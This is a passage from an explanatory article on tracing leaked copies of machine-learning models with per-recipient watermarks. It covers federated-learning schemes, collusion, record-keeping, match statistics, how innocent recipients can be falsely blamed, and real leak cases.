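In the main tests, which had ten clients, TraMark traced 99.6 per cent of copies and reduced accuracy by about half a percentage point. *FedTracker* traced 87.5 per cent in the same tests, and only 50 to 60 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. TraMark traced every copy in tests with 50 and 100 clients.

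By default, though, TraMark doesn't mark copies during the first half of training, because the server can't yet identify the unimportant weights. When clients had different kinds of data, marking from the start lowered accuracy by 4.65 percentage points.

Collusion is a bigger problem because TraMark's copies differ only in the weights reserved for the watermark. Two clients can find those weights by subtracting one copy from the other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying the other weights too, but they didn't test colluding clients. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues left TraMark out of their comparison because they considered it inherently vulnerable to collusion and early leaks.

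*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea of a separate mark to language models by putting the mark in the embedding table. The server first trains one word's row of numbers so that the word produces a prearranged response, such as a particular phrase at the end of an answer. It then copies that row into a different word's row for each client, so it only has to train one trigger. In Llama-2-7B, a row has only 4,096 of the model's seven billion weights.

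Clients fine-tune small adapters and do not change the embedding table, so their training does not erase or mix the marks. The investigator puts each client's trigger word into ordinary questions and checks for the response. In the main tests, with ten clients, copies gave the response to their own trigger word at least 95 per cent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues assume that clients don't collude and don't know about the marks. Two colluders would find that their embedding tables differ in only two rows, one for each trigger word. Each could replace its marked row with the ordinary one from the other's copy, leaving no mark. The code that gives every recipient a single 1 in a different position has the same weakness.

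If the federation started from a public model, one client could do this alone by comparing its embedding table with the published version. A client who knows the method may also be able to calculate its own trigger word, because the server derives the word from the client's digital signature.

### How BlackCATT trains copies to survive averaging

BlackCATT, the 2026 scheme by Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues, uses the same arrangement tried on the digit classifier. All clients share one set of 250 triggers, and a Tardos code gives each client its own labels for them.

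The main experiments had 20 clients. In each round, the server

1. collects trained copies from ten randomly chosen clients and averages the changes they made;
2. adds that average change to all 20 clients' copies;
3. trains each copy briefly on the triggers, using that client's labels;
4. adjusts the triggers; and
5. sends the copies out.

The second step, called task arithmetic, preserves the marks. In the earlier example, the average change was +0.02. Adding it to the marked values 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50 gives 0.53, 0.51 and 0.52, so every copy benefits from the others' training and remains distinct.

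The third step prepares the copies for collusion. While training the hospital's copy, the server picks five other clients at random and averages the hospital's copy with each of theirs, as two colluders would. It then adds a penalty if an average gives neither client's labels. For client *j*, the total to minimise is

E(*j*'s labels, *j*'s copy) + 0.1 × Σₘ min[E(*j*'s labels, average of *j* and *m*), E(*m*'s labels, average of *j* and *m*)].

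E measures how badly a model reproduces a set of labels, and *m* runs over the five other clients. Taking the smaller error lets the averaged model follow either colluder, which pushes merged models towards satisfying the marking assumption.

The fourth step adjusts the triggers, which start as random noise. In each round, the server changes their pixels slightly to lower the total error across all 20 copies, keeping each trigger within a fixed distance of its starting image. Smaller differences between the copies can then produce different labels, so the marks interfere less with the main task. Without this step, the marks took much longer to become readable.

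A host could filter out random noise, so Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues also tried starting from pictures of paintings and allowing only a quarter as much change. These triggers were less obvious, but merged copies broke the marking assumption more often and the models performed slightly worse on the main task.

The last addition limits drift, which is worst in networks with batch-normalisation layers. The server runs 500 paintings unrelated to the main task through every copy, and adds a penalty when a copy's outputs differ from those of a model made by averaging all 20 copies. This keeps the copies' outputs similar on ordinary images while letting them differ on the triggers. The server doesn't need the clients' data or labels for the paintings to do this.

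### The colluders BlackCATT missed

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested two image classifiers, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For each coalition size, they picked 100 random groups of clients, averaged the copies within each group, and ran all 250 triggers through each merged model. A missed detection means the investigator couldn't accuse any member of the group.

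After the final round, tracing missed no coalitions of two, either with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 or with VGG16 on CIFAR-10. It also missed no coalitions of five with ResNet18, but it missed 54 per cent of them with VGG16. Zero misses in 100 trials is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3 per cent.

The length of the code may explain much of the difference. BlackCATT limits the chance of accusing any given innocent client to one in a million. At that limit, the approximate formula for a binary Tardos code gives about 1,700 positions for five colluders and 270 for two. Using ten symbols instead of two shortens the code by about 80 per cent, to roughly 340 and 55 positions. So 250 triggers are plenty for two colluders but too few for five, even if the merged model satisfies the marking assumption. With 100 labels, the code can be shorter still. But the two settings also used different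 networks, so the number of labels may not be the only reason.

Colluders can also leak an earlier version. This creates a further problem, because the server keeps changing the triggers and the investigator may not know which round the copy came from. The table shows the percentage of coalitions missed with the final triggers and, in brackets, with the triggers from the round of the leak:

| Classifier | Round of leak | Accuracy | Two colluders missed | Five colluders missed |
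|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.5% | 100 (63) | 100 (100) |
| | 500 | 87.5% | 20 (0) | 94 (50) |
| | 1,000 | 87.6% | 0 (0) | 81 (55) |
| | 1,500 | 87.6% | 0 (0) | 54 (54) |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 250 | 68.9% | 72 (8) | 100 (82) |
| | 500 | 69.4% | 0 (0) | 39 (13) |
| | 1,000 | 69.7% | 0 (0) | 11 (1) |
| | 1,500 | 70.2% | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Two colluders who leaked the VGG16 model at round 250 would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy, and the server would never catch them using the final triggers. The server should therefore save old versions of the triggers. For ResNet18, using the right version cut the misses at round 250 from 72 to 8 per cent. It helped less with VGG16, where 63 per cent of pairs were still missed, so some of those early copies were not yet well marked.

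The server can speed up the marking by adjusting the triggers more often. With five adjustments per round instead of one, the investigator could catch half of all pairs at round 125 rather than 255 for ResNet18. The researchers consider a 50 per cent chance of being caught a sufficient deterrent. With the final triggers, the share of pairs leaking at round 250 that the investigator missed fell from 72 to 43 per cent. The extra adjustments required more computing and lowered the model's best accuracy by about one percentage point.

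Colluders can also prune the merged model and then fine-tune it on all their data. Heavier pruning helped them escape detection more often but also lowered the model's accuracy. Larger coalitions had an extra advantage because they had more data to restore the lost accuracy. Detection remained likely for up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100.

These results come from clients with similar data. Clients with very different patients, such as a children's hospital and a cancer clinic, might send updates that make the copies diverge more. BlackCATT also needs a classifier's fixed list of labels. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues suggest that a generative model would need something extra, such as a private classifier that turns its outputs into labels. So far, the schemes that can trace colluding clients are for image classifiers. EmbTracker works on language models but assumes that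 nobody colludes.

### Secure aggregation and trust in the server

A client's update can expose something about its data, so some federations use secure aggregation, which reveals only the total of the updates to the server. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the hospital's change is 0.3, the laboratory's is 0.5 and their secret number is 7, the hospital sends 7.3 and the laboratory sends −6.5. Neither change can be worked out from what the server receives, but the two numbers still add up to the total of 0.8.

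Secure aggregation doesn't rule out marking, because the server can mark the copies it sends out without seeing what each client sends back. *FedTracker* works this way and assumes that the server sees only combined updates.

BlackCATT could probably work this way too. Its server collects each trained copy separately, but the calculation needs only the average change. The server has a record of what it sent to each client, so it can subtract the average of those copies from the average of the returned ones. TraMark would need a redesign, since its server uses each client's changes to the reserved weights. The server could perhaps ignore those changes and keep its own record of those weights.

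Clients can instead add the marks themselves, so that they don't have to trust the server. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González describe one such scheme, FedCIP, which is compatible with secure aggregation. However, the investigator needs leaked weights from several rounds to narrow a leak down to one client, and a leaker can keep just one good version. Marking by clients also relies on the leaker's help, and Yu and colleagues point out that a guilty client has no reason to reveal its own mark.

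Marking copies individually also makes secure aggregation easier to abuse. Clients with marked copies can't compare checksums to confirm that they all received the same model, so a dishonest server could send one client a normal copy and send the others copies designed to produce almost no change during training. The total would then be close to that one client's update, which secure aggregation was supposed to hide. Clients could guard against this by having an auditor check that the copies differ only as much as the marking requires.

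All the server-side schemes assume an honest server. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, because the server could collude with clients. Like any distributor, it could also leak a client's copy itself. The conflict of interest is greater when the server also trains the model on its own data, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A federation of competing companies would do better to have an outsider run the server, or at least to have someone with no use for the model do the marking and tracing.

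## Keeping records and reading a leaked copy

A mark recovered from a leaked file identifies a recipient only when someone looks it up in the distributor's records. The distributor has to keep these records from the day it issues the first copy, because records it puts together after a leak won't be convincing.

### What to record before a leak

Suppose the developer has 100 recipients and sends the university laboratory its copy in March. The registry entry might look like this:

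| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recipient | University laboratory, copy 0417 |
| Named custodian | The researcher who signed for the file, and a deputy |
| Release | Version 2.1 |
| Codewords | One for each mark in the copy |
| Seed and program | The secret seed and the exact version of the marking program |
| Checksums | One for the whole file and one for each weight matrix |
| Delivery | 3 March, 14:05 UTC, with the download account and network address |
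| Terms | Licence version and date of signature |

The custodian can say who else at the laboratory had access. The distributor also has to keep the secret biases for a Tardos code and the triggers for black-box marks.

Tracing a leak also requires the unmarked original of each release, to compare with the leaked weights. The original should stay offline, opening it should require two people, and every opening should be logged.

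The licence should state that each recipient's copy is individually marked, without describing the marks. It can also require recipients to keep access logs, report a theft promptly and ask before reordering the weights for security reasons. A recipient who reports a theft before the model appears online has a dated record in its favour.

### Who holds the records

MPAI (2026), a non-profit standards body, defines the roles in its specification *Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies*. The Architect designs the network, the Trainer trains it, and the Tracker supplies and applies the marking method. The Distributor hands out the marked model, and a Generic user is anyone the Distributor meant to have it. An Attacker is anyone who modifies the marked model, so a licensee who innocently fine-tunes a copy counts as one. The specification lists Architects, Trainers, Trackers and Generic users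 as possible Attackers but omits the Distributor, which is a serious gap because the Distributor's staff may hold every recipient's copy.

Different people should act as Tracker and Distributor. The Tracker records which codeword belongs to copy 0417, the Distributor records that the laboratory has that copy, and neither sees the other's record. After a leak, the Tracker reports a copy number before anyone looks up the name, so the Tracker can't favour or target a particular customer. The Distributor's staff could still leak the laboratory's file, so they should delete each copy after delivering it.

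In *GENIE* (2024), a scheme for networks that predict missing links in graphs, an outside judge supplies the data for the mark when the owner registers the model. If a dispute arises, the judge checks file hashes (checksums) against the record. *FIT-Print* (2025) also relies on a trusted institution, which registers identifiers with a timestamp. The paper says no such institution exists yet and suggests that patent offices or AI regulators could take on the job.

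### Preventing later changes to the records

A commitment lets the distributor prove that it hasn't altered a record, without revealing the record in advance. The distributor adds a long random number to the registry entry, calculates a checksum of both, and publishes the checksum with an independent timestamp. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the entry's contents and testing the guess against the published checksum. In a dispute, the distributor reveals the entry and the random number to an auditor, who repeats the calculation.

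If the distributor commits to each entry separately, it can open the laboratory's entry without revealing its other customers. But a dishonest distributor could commit to two versions of an entry and later open whichever suits it. Numbering the entries and including the previous commitment in each new one prevents this, because each copy then has a single place in the chain.

The rules for reading a mark need the same protection. *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception* (Li and Shen, 2025) recommends committing to the secret key, the decoder, the threshold, how the threshold was calibrated, and a checksum of the reference model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) says a judge should use the same threshold for every claim and choose it before receiving any. MPAI's 2026 specification does not cover cryptographic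 tools, so a distributor that follows it has to add the commitments itself.

A commitment proves that an entry is old but not that it was correct. The distributor can reduce the risk of a wrong entry by asking the recipient to sign for the file's checksum on delivery.

### From the leaked file to a codeword

The investigator first saves the complete download, the page that linked to it, the poster's username, the comments and the time, because a post can disappear within hours. The investigator immediately calculates a checksum of the file, locks the saved version against changes and works on a duplicate.

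Comparing checksums takes minutes and may be enough. If the leaked file's checksum matches a recipient's in the registry, the file is an exact duplicate of that recipient's copy, and the investigator doesn't need to read the mark. Editing one character of the model's description changes the checksum of the whole file, so the investigator should compare each weight matrix too. Only matrices that differ between recipients can help identify the source. If the distributor marked only the embedding table, the other matrices will be the same in every recipient's copy.

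Files shared with the leaked weights may hold clues, such as the download link in the LLaMA torrent. Model files often have a header giving the original name, the program that converted them, or a folder path containing a username. Since anyone can edit these details, the investigator should check them against download and account logs.

Next, the investigator must identify which release the file came from. The number of layers and the vocabulary size usually narrow the choice, and comparing the file's weights with each remaining original should identify the right one. If the distributor reordered the weights, the investigator can sort them before comparing. Choosing the wrong release is a serious mistake because the marks read from the file will then be more or less random.

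Leaked models often resurface in another file format. Conversion programs rename matrices, join several into one or swap their rows and columns. Some also reorder the rows of the query and key matrices, which an investigator could mistake for an attempt to remove the mark.

If somebody has quantised the model, the investigator multiplies each stored integer by its scale to get an approximate weight. With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.093 becomes the integer 5, which converts back to 0.10. The error of 0.007 is permanent, but a mark spread over thousands of weights can survive because the errors largely cancel out.

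Reordered and rescaled weights take more work. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* describes how to line them up with the original:

1. Multiply the gains of each normalisation step into the matrices that follow, which cancels any rescaling between them.
2. If somebody has rotated the model's internal coordinates, work out the rotation by comparing the two embedding tables, and reverse it.
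3. Multiply each attention head's query matrix by its key matrix, and its value matrix by its output matrix. Paired changes leave these products the same, so the investigator can use them to match leaked heads with original ones.
4. Calculate the change that remains inside each head, and reverse it.

Realigning the weights makes projected marks and adapter marks readable, but it would erase a mark that consists of the weights' arrangement, such as the one devised by Fernandez and colleagues. The investigator has to read that kind of mark first.

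When reading the codeword, the investigator should record how clear each symbol is and leave doubtful positions blank. For each position, the mixture-of-experts scheme PPMoE lists every symbol that passes a threshold fixed before distribution. Normally only one symbol passes. An empty list suggests damage, and two or more symbols suggest that recipients pooled their copies. Reading an unaltered model with 6.9 billion weights took 2.9 seconds on one GPU.

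Finally, the investigator scores every copy in the registry, including those issued to the developer's own staff. If they scored only the suspected recipient's copy, they would have no other scores to compare it with.

### How surprising a match is

Suppose each codeword has 64 random bytes, and 8 of the bytes recovered from the leaked file agree with the laboratory's. A byte has 256 possible values, so an unrelated recipient has a 1/256 chance of matching at each position. The probability of 8 or more matches is

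Σ C(64, *k*) × (1/256)^*k* × (255/256)^(64 − *k*), summed from *k* = 8 to 64,

where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of 64. The result is 1.98 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion.

That is the probability for one recipient chosen in advance, but the investigator compared the leaked string with all 100 codewords and picked the best match. Corrected for the number of recipients, the probability is

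1 − (1 − 1.98 × 10⁻¹⁰)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.98 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 2 in 100 million. Fernandez and colleagues give a figure of similar size for such a match.

With 8 matching bytes, the correction makes no practical difference. It matters much more for weaker matches:

| Matching bytes | One unrelated recipient | Any of 100 | Any of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 8,150 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 9 |
| 5 | 1 in 175,000 | 1 in 1,750 | 1 in 175 |
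| 6 | 1 in 4.6 million | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 4,600 |
| 8 | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 51 million | 1 in 5 million |

If a distributor with 1,000 recipients ignored the correction for multiple comparisons, it would treat a 4-byte match as strong evidence, although an unrelated model would produce such a match in one of every nine investigations. The correction should use the number of codewords compared, not the number of recipients who seem suspicious afterwards. An investigator who tries five releases with 100 recipients each should correct for 500 comparisons.

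The threshold has to be fixed in advance because, as the table shows, accepting 5 bytes instead of 6 makes a coincidence 26 times as likely.

### When the bytes are not independent

The calculation assumes that the distributor drew each byte of each codeword independently. If it instead drew only 16 random bytes and wrote each one four times to protect against damage, eight matching bytes could come from two chance matches, each counted four times. The probability that an unrelated recipient matches at least eight bytes then rises to about 1 in 570, and the probability that at least one of 100 such recipients does is 16 per cent. If the first 8 bytes of every codeword identified the release, every recipient's codeword would match the leaked copy in those bytes.

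Damage to the leaked file doesn't cause this problem. Fine-tuning might corrupt a run of neighbouring bytes, but an innocent recipient's random bytes would still match the remaining bytes only by chance. The 1/256 figure doesn't apply to a Tardos code, which has its own score.

Some marks can't have freely chosen symbols. Li and Shen mark graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, and derive each bit from a property of a secret test graph. Their limit on the false-match probability therefore includes a dependence factor *c*:

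exp[−2 × (1 − *c*) × *m* × (*τ*/*m* − 1/2)²],

where *m* is the number of bits and *τ* is the number that must match. With 128 bits and a threshold of 94, the limit is just under one in a million if the bits are independent (*c* = 0). If *c* is 0.5, it is about 9 in 10,000. They warn that finding little correlation between pairs of bits doesn't prove that *c* is small.

A distributor can use simulation to estimate the probability that one unrelated recipient's codeword would match the leaked string as well as the laboratory's does. It generates a million new codewords by the same method it used for the originals, including any repetition or shared header, and scores them against the leaked string. The proportion that score at least as high as the laboratory's is the estimate. If none do, the distributor can be 95 per cent confident that the probability is below 3 in a million. This bound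 is much weaker than 2 in 10 billion, but it doesn't depend on the formula.

### Reading a second mark

The investigator should then repeat the reading with a second mark, written with a different key in different weights and containing its own randomly drawn codeword. If both marks contain the same codeword, an innocent recipient's codeword that happens to resemble the first reading will resemble the second one too.

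With separate codewords, two weak results can together give strong evidence. If the laboratory matches 4 bytes of each mark, the probability that one unrelated recipient would match both by chance is (1/8,150)², and across 100 recipients it is about 1.5 in a million. Li and Shen caution that multiplying probabilities like this is valid only if the two tests are independent, and that using different test inputs doesn't guarantee independence. The distributor also has to decide beforehand how to combine the results and what to do if they disagree.

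A second mark can't correct a mistake in the registry. If a clerk swapped two recipients' entries, both marks will point to the same wrong name.

### If there is only a service or a fine-tuned descendant

When the model is available only through a website, the investigator has no file to compare or realign, so the evidence is a log of the questions, replies, times, account and settings. Repeating a few triggers at the end can help detect whether the host switched models partway through.

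PPMoE has a method for reading its codeword from such a service. The distributor holds all the adapters, so it can build a model with any codeword and calculate how likely that model would have been to give the service's replies. There are too many codewords to try them all, so the distributor picks the best symbol for each position separately, then revises the symbols one at a time until no change makes the replies more likely. With text replies alone, the method used 128 queries per copy and recovered the full codeword in 234 of 240 trials. When the service also gave probabilities, it used 256 queries and succeeded in 239. The distributor then compares each position with the unmarked original and rejects the symbol if the replies are more likely under the original. This test rejected every unmarked model, but the trials used the researchers' own models, served without any attempt to hide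 the mark.

If the service blocks the triggers or withholds information needed for the test, the test has not taken place. Li and Shen recommend recording this as a failure of access, not a score of zero.

Fine-tuned versions of a leaked copy pose a different problem because they also contain changes from someone else's training. If several people have fine-tuned the same leaked copy, averaging their versions should make the mark clearer, because they share the mark but differ in their training changes. The investigator first has to confirm that they all come from one leak.

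Sometimes a user publishes only an adapter, which contains none of the leaked weights. If the distributor gave each recipient a different arrangement of the weights, the adapter may work properly only on the copy it was trained for. The investigator could try it on each recipient's copy in turn. This test can't be used on a model distilled from the leaked one.

### When to stop at "ours, source unknown"

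The investigator should report "ours, source unknown" if the ownership evidence is good but no recipient reaches the threshold, if the two marks disagree, or if the registry entry doesn't match its commitment. PPMoE also abstains when different coalitions could have produced the same mixture of symbols. With its default code, it identified every member of coalitions of up to eight among 1,000 licensees and up to five among 10,000.

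Each further attempt with a different threshold, key or way of cleaning up the file adds another chance of naming somebody by coincidence. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, 20 independent attempts together have about a 2 per cent chance. Li and Shen's audit procedure therefore forbids changing the settings, searching for new keys or leaving out failed tests.

### How to report the result

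For the laboratory's copy, the Tracker's report might read:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaked file | Checksum, source and time of download |
| Release | Version 2.1 |
| Best match | Copy 0417, 8 of 64 bytes |
| Runner-up | Copy 0093, 2 of 64 bytes |
| Copies compared | 100 |
| Probability of coincidence | About 2 in 100 million that any unrelated recipient would match 8 or more bytes |
| Threshold | 6 bytes, committed before distribution |
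| Second mark | Copy 0417, from a separate codeword |
| Assumptions | Secret, independently drawn codewords; correct release; accurate registry |
| Conclusion | The file comes from copy 0417; the marks do not show who leaked it |

With 100 recipients, a runner-up with 2 matching bytes is normal. If the runner-up had 7, coincidence would be unlikely to explain either recipient's matches, and the two may have pooled their copies. If the top two had 3 and 2, neither result would be evidence against a recipient.

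The probability of a coincidental match is not the probability that the laboratory is innocent. It also does not account for human error. If one registry entry in 10,000 is wrong, a wrong entry is 5,000 times as likely as a coincidental match, so the report should also give the results of any checks on the registry.

The distributor should also report how often its reading method made mistakes in tests. The standard procedure, given in MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025), understates the false-positive rate. The tester takes *M* models, makes *D* marked versions of each, alters all the files, including the unmarked ones, and divides the number of false positives by the total number of files, *M* × (*D* + 1). With 10 models and 100 marked versions of each, only 10 of the 1,010 files are unmarked. A program that wrongly found a mark in five of those 10 would have a reported false-positive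 rate of 0.5 per cent. The correct rate is 50 per cent, which the tester would get by dividing by the number of unmarked models. The distributor should separately count how often the program named the wrong recipient for a marked copy, because MPAI's false-positive count covers only whether a mark is present.

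## How an innocent recipient can be blamed

The report on copy 0417 gives a probability of about 2 in 100 million for a coincidental match, but the laboratory that received the copy may still have done nothing wrong. The distributor can identify the wrong copy by chance, because an assumption failed, or because a coalition imitated another recipient's mark. Even when the distributor identifies the copy correctly, someone other than its recipient may have leaked it.

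### Chance

Suppose a distributor has 10,000 recipients and sets its threshold so that each innocent recipient has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it. The chance of accusing an innocent recipient by coincidence is then about 1 per cent in a single investigation and nearly 10 per cent over ten. To reduce the risk to one in a thousand per investigation, the distributor must lower each innocent recipient's chance to one in ten million. If innocent scores follow a bell curve, this only requires raising the threshold from 4.75 to 5.2 standard deviations above the average.

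If nobody in the registry leaked the model, for example because a thief took the unmarked original, any name the distributor gives will be wrong. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested this with BlackCATT, their scheme for federated learning. They saw no false accusations when they limited the chance of one to the normal one in a million per client, so they raised the limit to one in ten to make errors frequent enough to count. When a real coalition had leaked a model, the investigator named the wrong client in at most 4.2 per cent of trials. When the suspect was an unrelated model, the investigator accused somebody in 8.4 per cent of trials. The rate was probably lower with a real coalition because a guilty client usually crosses the accusation threshold first, which ends the investigation before an innocent client can cross it.

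Both rates are well within what the theory allows, because the one-in-ten limit applies separately to each of up to 60 clients.

### An assumption that failed

BlackCATT also produced false accusations that chance cannot explain, after the researchers changed κ, the setting that controls how evenly the code spreads its labels. At the normal value of 0.5, each trigger has a few common labels and many rare ones, while at 100 all ten labels are almost equally common. The even spread had worked better in earlier tests on a digit classifier.

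In BlackCATT, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that the higher value led to "non-negligible false accusations against specific users", particularly with the VGG16 image classifier when colluders heavily pruned a merged model and then retrained it.

According to the theory, an innocent client should almost never be blamed. With ten equally common labels, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts 0.33. The paper's formula sets the threshold for blame at about 141 points after 250 triggers. To reach it, an innocent client would have to match about 68 labels, compared with the 25 expected by chance.

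The formula assumes, however, that the triggers are unrelated to the labels. BlackCATT adjusts each trigger's pixels to make the copies more likely to output their assigned labels, so a trigger might come to look slightly like a frog. If pruning then removed most of the mark and retraining restored the network's ordinary behaviour, the network would label that trigger "frog". Every client whose codeword has "frog" at that position would gain points, including innocent ones. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues suspect that adjusting the triggers weakened the assumption in a similar way. The higher setting probably made the problem worse because it gives 3 points for every match, while matching a label that 60 per cent of clients share would otherwise add only 0.8.

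The earlier simulation, which used a million new codewords to check the probability of a match, would not detect this error. The new codewords had no influence on the triggers, so they would not share the real clients' bias. To detect it, the distributor has to merge real copies, prune and retrain the result, and see whether the investigation leads to anyone whose copy was not used.

### Coalitions that frame somebody

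A Tardos code protects innocent recipients even from coalitions larger than the distributor planned for, but other codes may not. *ZK-Trace* tested a code like the one in DeepMarks, which assumes that the distributor reads every bit correctly. The code led to accusations against innocent recipients in 50 per cent of coalitions, and in 58 per cent of those small enough for its guarantee to apply.

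A single misread bit can cast suspicion on innocent recipients. In the seven-user DeepMarks example, users 6 and 7 together leave the pattern 1100000. If the distributor misreads the first bit, the pattern becomes 0100000, which any three members of a group of four users could have produced. That group consists of users 6 and 7 and two innocent users.

A Tardos code can also fail if the colluders know an innocent recipient's codeword. Suppose they use that recipient's symbol wherever their own copies differ. The table gives the expected scores for 1,000 recipients, using the code lengths and approximate threshold from earlier and averaging over Tardos's biases:

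| Colluders | Positions in the code | Threshold | Average colluder's score | Framed recipient's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,315 | 190 | 280 | 280 |
| 3 | 2,959 | 290 | 310 | 940 |
| 5 | 8,217 | 480 | 350 | 3,490 |

If two colluders choose the victim's symbol wherever their own copies differ, they write the majority symbol of the three codewords at every position. All three recipients then have the same expected score, so the distributor can't tell the victim from the colluders by their scores. With three colluders, the victim scores about three times as much as the average colluder. With five, the victim scores about ten times as much, and the average colluder falls below the accusation threshold. The gap grows because a larger coalition's copies differ at more positions, which gives it more chances to choose the victim's symbol.

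Colluders could get an innocent recipient's codeword from the registry or from evidence that the distributor disclosed in an earlier dispute. In some schemes, recipients can estimate their own codewords from their copies, so colluders who stole a recipient's copy could do the same. After disclosing a codeword, the distributor should no longer rely on it to accuse that recipient.

### The limit on false accusations in ZK-Trace

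*ZK-Trace*, published in September 2026, calculates the risk of a false accusation from the string that the investigator actually recovered. Suppose there are *N* innocent recipients, the code has *m* positions and the threshold is *z*. The probability that any innocent recipient exceeds the threshold is at most

*N* × e^(−α*z*) × *M*₁ × *M*₂ × … × *M*ₘ.

The *M* for each position is the average of e^(α × points) over the symbols an innocent recipient might have there, given the position's bias and the recovered symbol. The formula holds for any positive α, so the investigator looks for the value that gives the lowest limit.

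The formula takes the recovered string as it is, errors included, which is why the reading errors don't have to be independent.

With ten recipients, 512 positions and a threshold of 101, for instance, the limit would be at most

10 × e^(−101²/1,024) ≈ 0.0005

if every bias were one half. This uses up half of the scheme's error budget of one in a thousand per investigation. The other half covers very negative scores, which can appear when a recipient tries to erase its codeword by training the copy towards the opposite one. ZK-Trace treats such a score as evidence of tampering, so it too can lead to an accusation.

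The 720 two-copy mixtures mentioned earlier came from 16 sets of ten copies, six trained on satellite-navigation data and ten on standard images. The investigator traced 712 of them, and the eight it missed were all mixtures of image classifiers. It also traced all 160 single copies. It never named an innocent recipient, and the calculated risk was within the budget in all 880 cases.

Even if the true error rate were one in a thousand, 880 independent trials would have about a 41 per cent chance of showing no errors, so these results don't confirm the one-in-a-thousand limit. The limit therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that innocent recipients' codewords are independent of the leaked string. The paper acknowledges that the experiments do not establish this.

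That test used marks in the weights, which lowered each copy's accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. ZK-Trace also offers a feature-based mark, which the investigator reads from the network's internal responses to a fixed set of inputs. This mark is meant to survive distillation. It did so in all 20 runs in which the student model learned to imitate the original's internal responses, and in 19 of 20 when the student also had a different architecture. When the student learned only from the original's outputs, the mark disappeared every time.

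The feature-based mark reduced accuracy by 4.8 points on navigation data and 6.1 on images. A station that relies on the classifier to detect jamming might reasonably refuse a copy that is noticeably less accurate than the original.

### The right copy and the wrong person

In December 2015, Quentin Tarantino's *The Hateful Eight* appeared on pirate sites before its release. Investigators linked the leak to a screener sent to Andrew Kosove, joint head of the production company Alcon Entertainment. He said he had never received it and didn't know anyone had delivered it, according to TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener to Alcon Executive*. LAist reported that an assistant at his office had signed for the DVD, and that federal investigators were still trying to find out what happened to it next.

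TheWrap said the pirated copy had none of the watermarks associated with awards voters, but LAist cited a report that a watermark had led to Kosove. TheWrap probably meant visible marks, and LAist a hidden one. If the hidden mark was correct, it identified the person the studio had addressed the disc to, who may never have touched it.

Another leak that month is a clearer example. While working on a studio lot, a man took screeners of *The Revenant* and *The Peanuts Movie* without permission, copied them onto a portable drive and uploaded them from home. More than a million people downloaded *The Revenant* within six weeks, according to *Lancaster Man Sentenced and Ordered to Pay More Than $1 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office). After he pleaded guilty, the judge sentenced him to eight months' home detention and ordered him to pay $1.12 million. A recipient mark on either screener would have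 pointed to its intended recipient rather than to him.

In an English libel case decided in 2022, the leaker and the holder of the blamed account were different people, but the account holder was not innocent. Coleen Rooney had planted invented stories on her private Instagram account to catch whoever was passing her posts to *The Sun*, and publicly blamed Rebekah Vardy's account. The judge found that Vardy's agent, Caroline Watt, had probably passed the posts to a journalist. According to Inforrm (2022), the judge also found that Vardy knew of this, condoned it and sent Watt screenshots. The legal chambers 5RB noted that the judge reached a conclusion about each post from the cumulative evidence, including Watt's access to Vardy's account and her history of supplying other posts. The planted stories could not have distinguished Vardy from Watt, since both could see them.

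A recipient may also be blamed after sharing a copy for an innocent reason. In the failed Tesla email trap that The Intercept described, a leak of the copy that the general counsel forwarded would have pointed to that lawyer. Similarly, a researcher might be blamed for a leak after putting model weights on a shared server for colleagues to use.

Marking also gives a would-be leaker a reason to steal another recipient's copy. If a licensee published a copy stolen from a hospital, the mark would identify the hospital instead of the licensee.

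### From the copy to the person

Bayes' rule shows how much doubt can remain after a correct match. Suppose the distributor is practically certain that a leaked file came from copy 0417. Before the leak, it would have estimated the chances of four ways in which that copy might get out within a year. All four would leave the same mark in the leaked file, so the mark doesn't change their relative likelihood. To get the probability of each explanation, the distributor divides its chance by the total, which is 10 in 1,000:

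| Who leaked copy 0417 | Chance in a year | Probability after the match |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's named custodian | 2 in 1,000 | 20% |
| Another employee or contractor of the laboratory | 4 in 1,000 | 40% |
| A thief who broke into the laboratory's systems | 3 in 1,000 | 30% |
| Somebody on the distributor's staff | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

The distributor can be 90 per cent confident that the copy left the laboratory, but only 60 per cent confident that somebody working there leaked it. The custodian named in the registry is probably innocent.

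The estimates are invented, and a real distributor would have trouble making good ones, but different figures would not let the mark separate the four explanations. Other evidence can. Suppose the laboratory's logs show that the custodian's account copied the file to a private drive the night before the leak. If such an entry has a 50 per cent chance of appearing when the custodian is guilty and a 5 per cent chance otherwise, the probability of guilt rises to

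(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 71 per cent.

That is still too low to name the custodian in public, since a thief could have used the account.

A registry error is a fifth possible explanation. At the rate of one in 10,000 assumed earlier, the risk is small compared with the risk of theft, but it could be much larger if the distributor reissued copies in a hurry or moved the records between systems.

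### The distributor as a suspect

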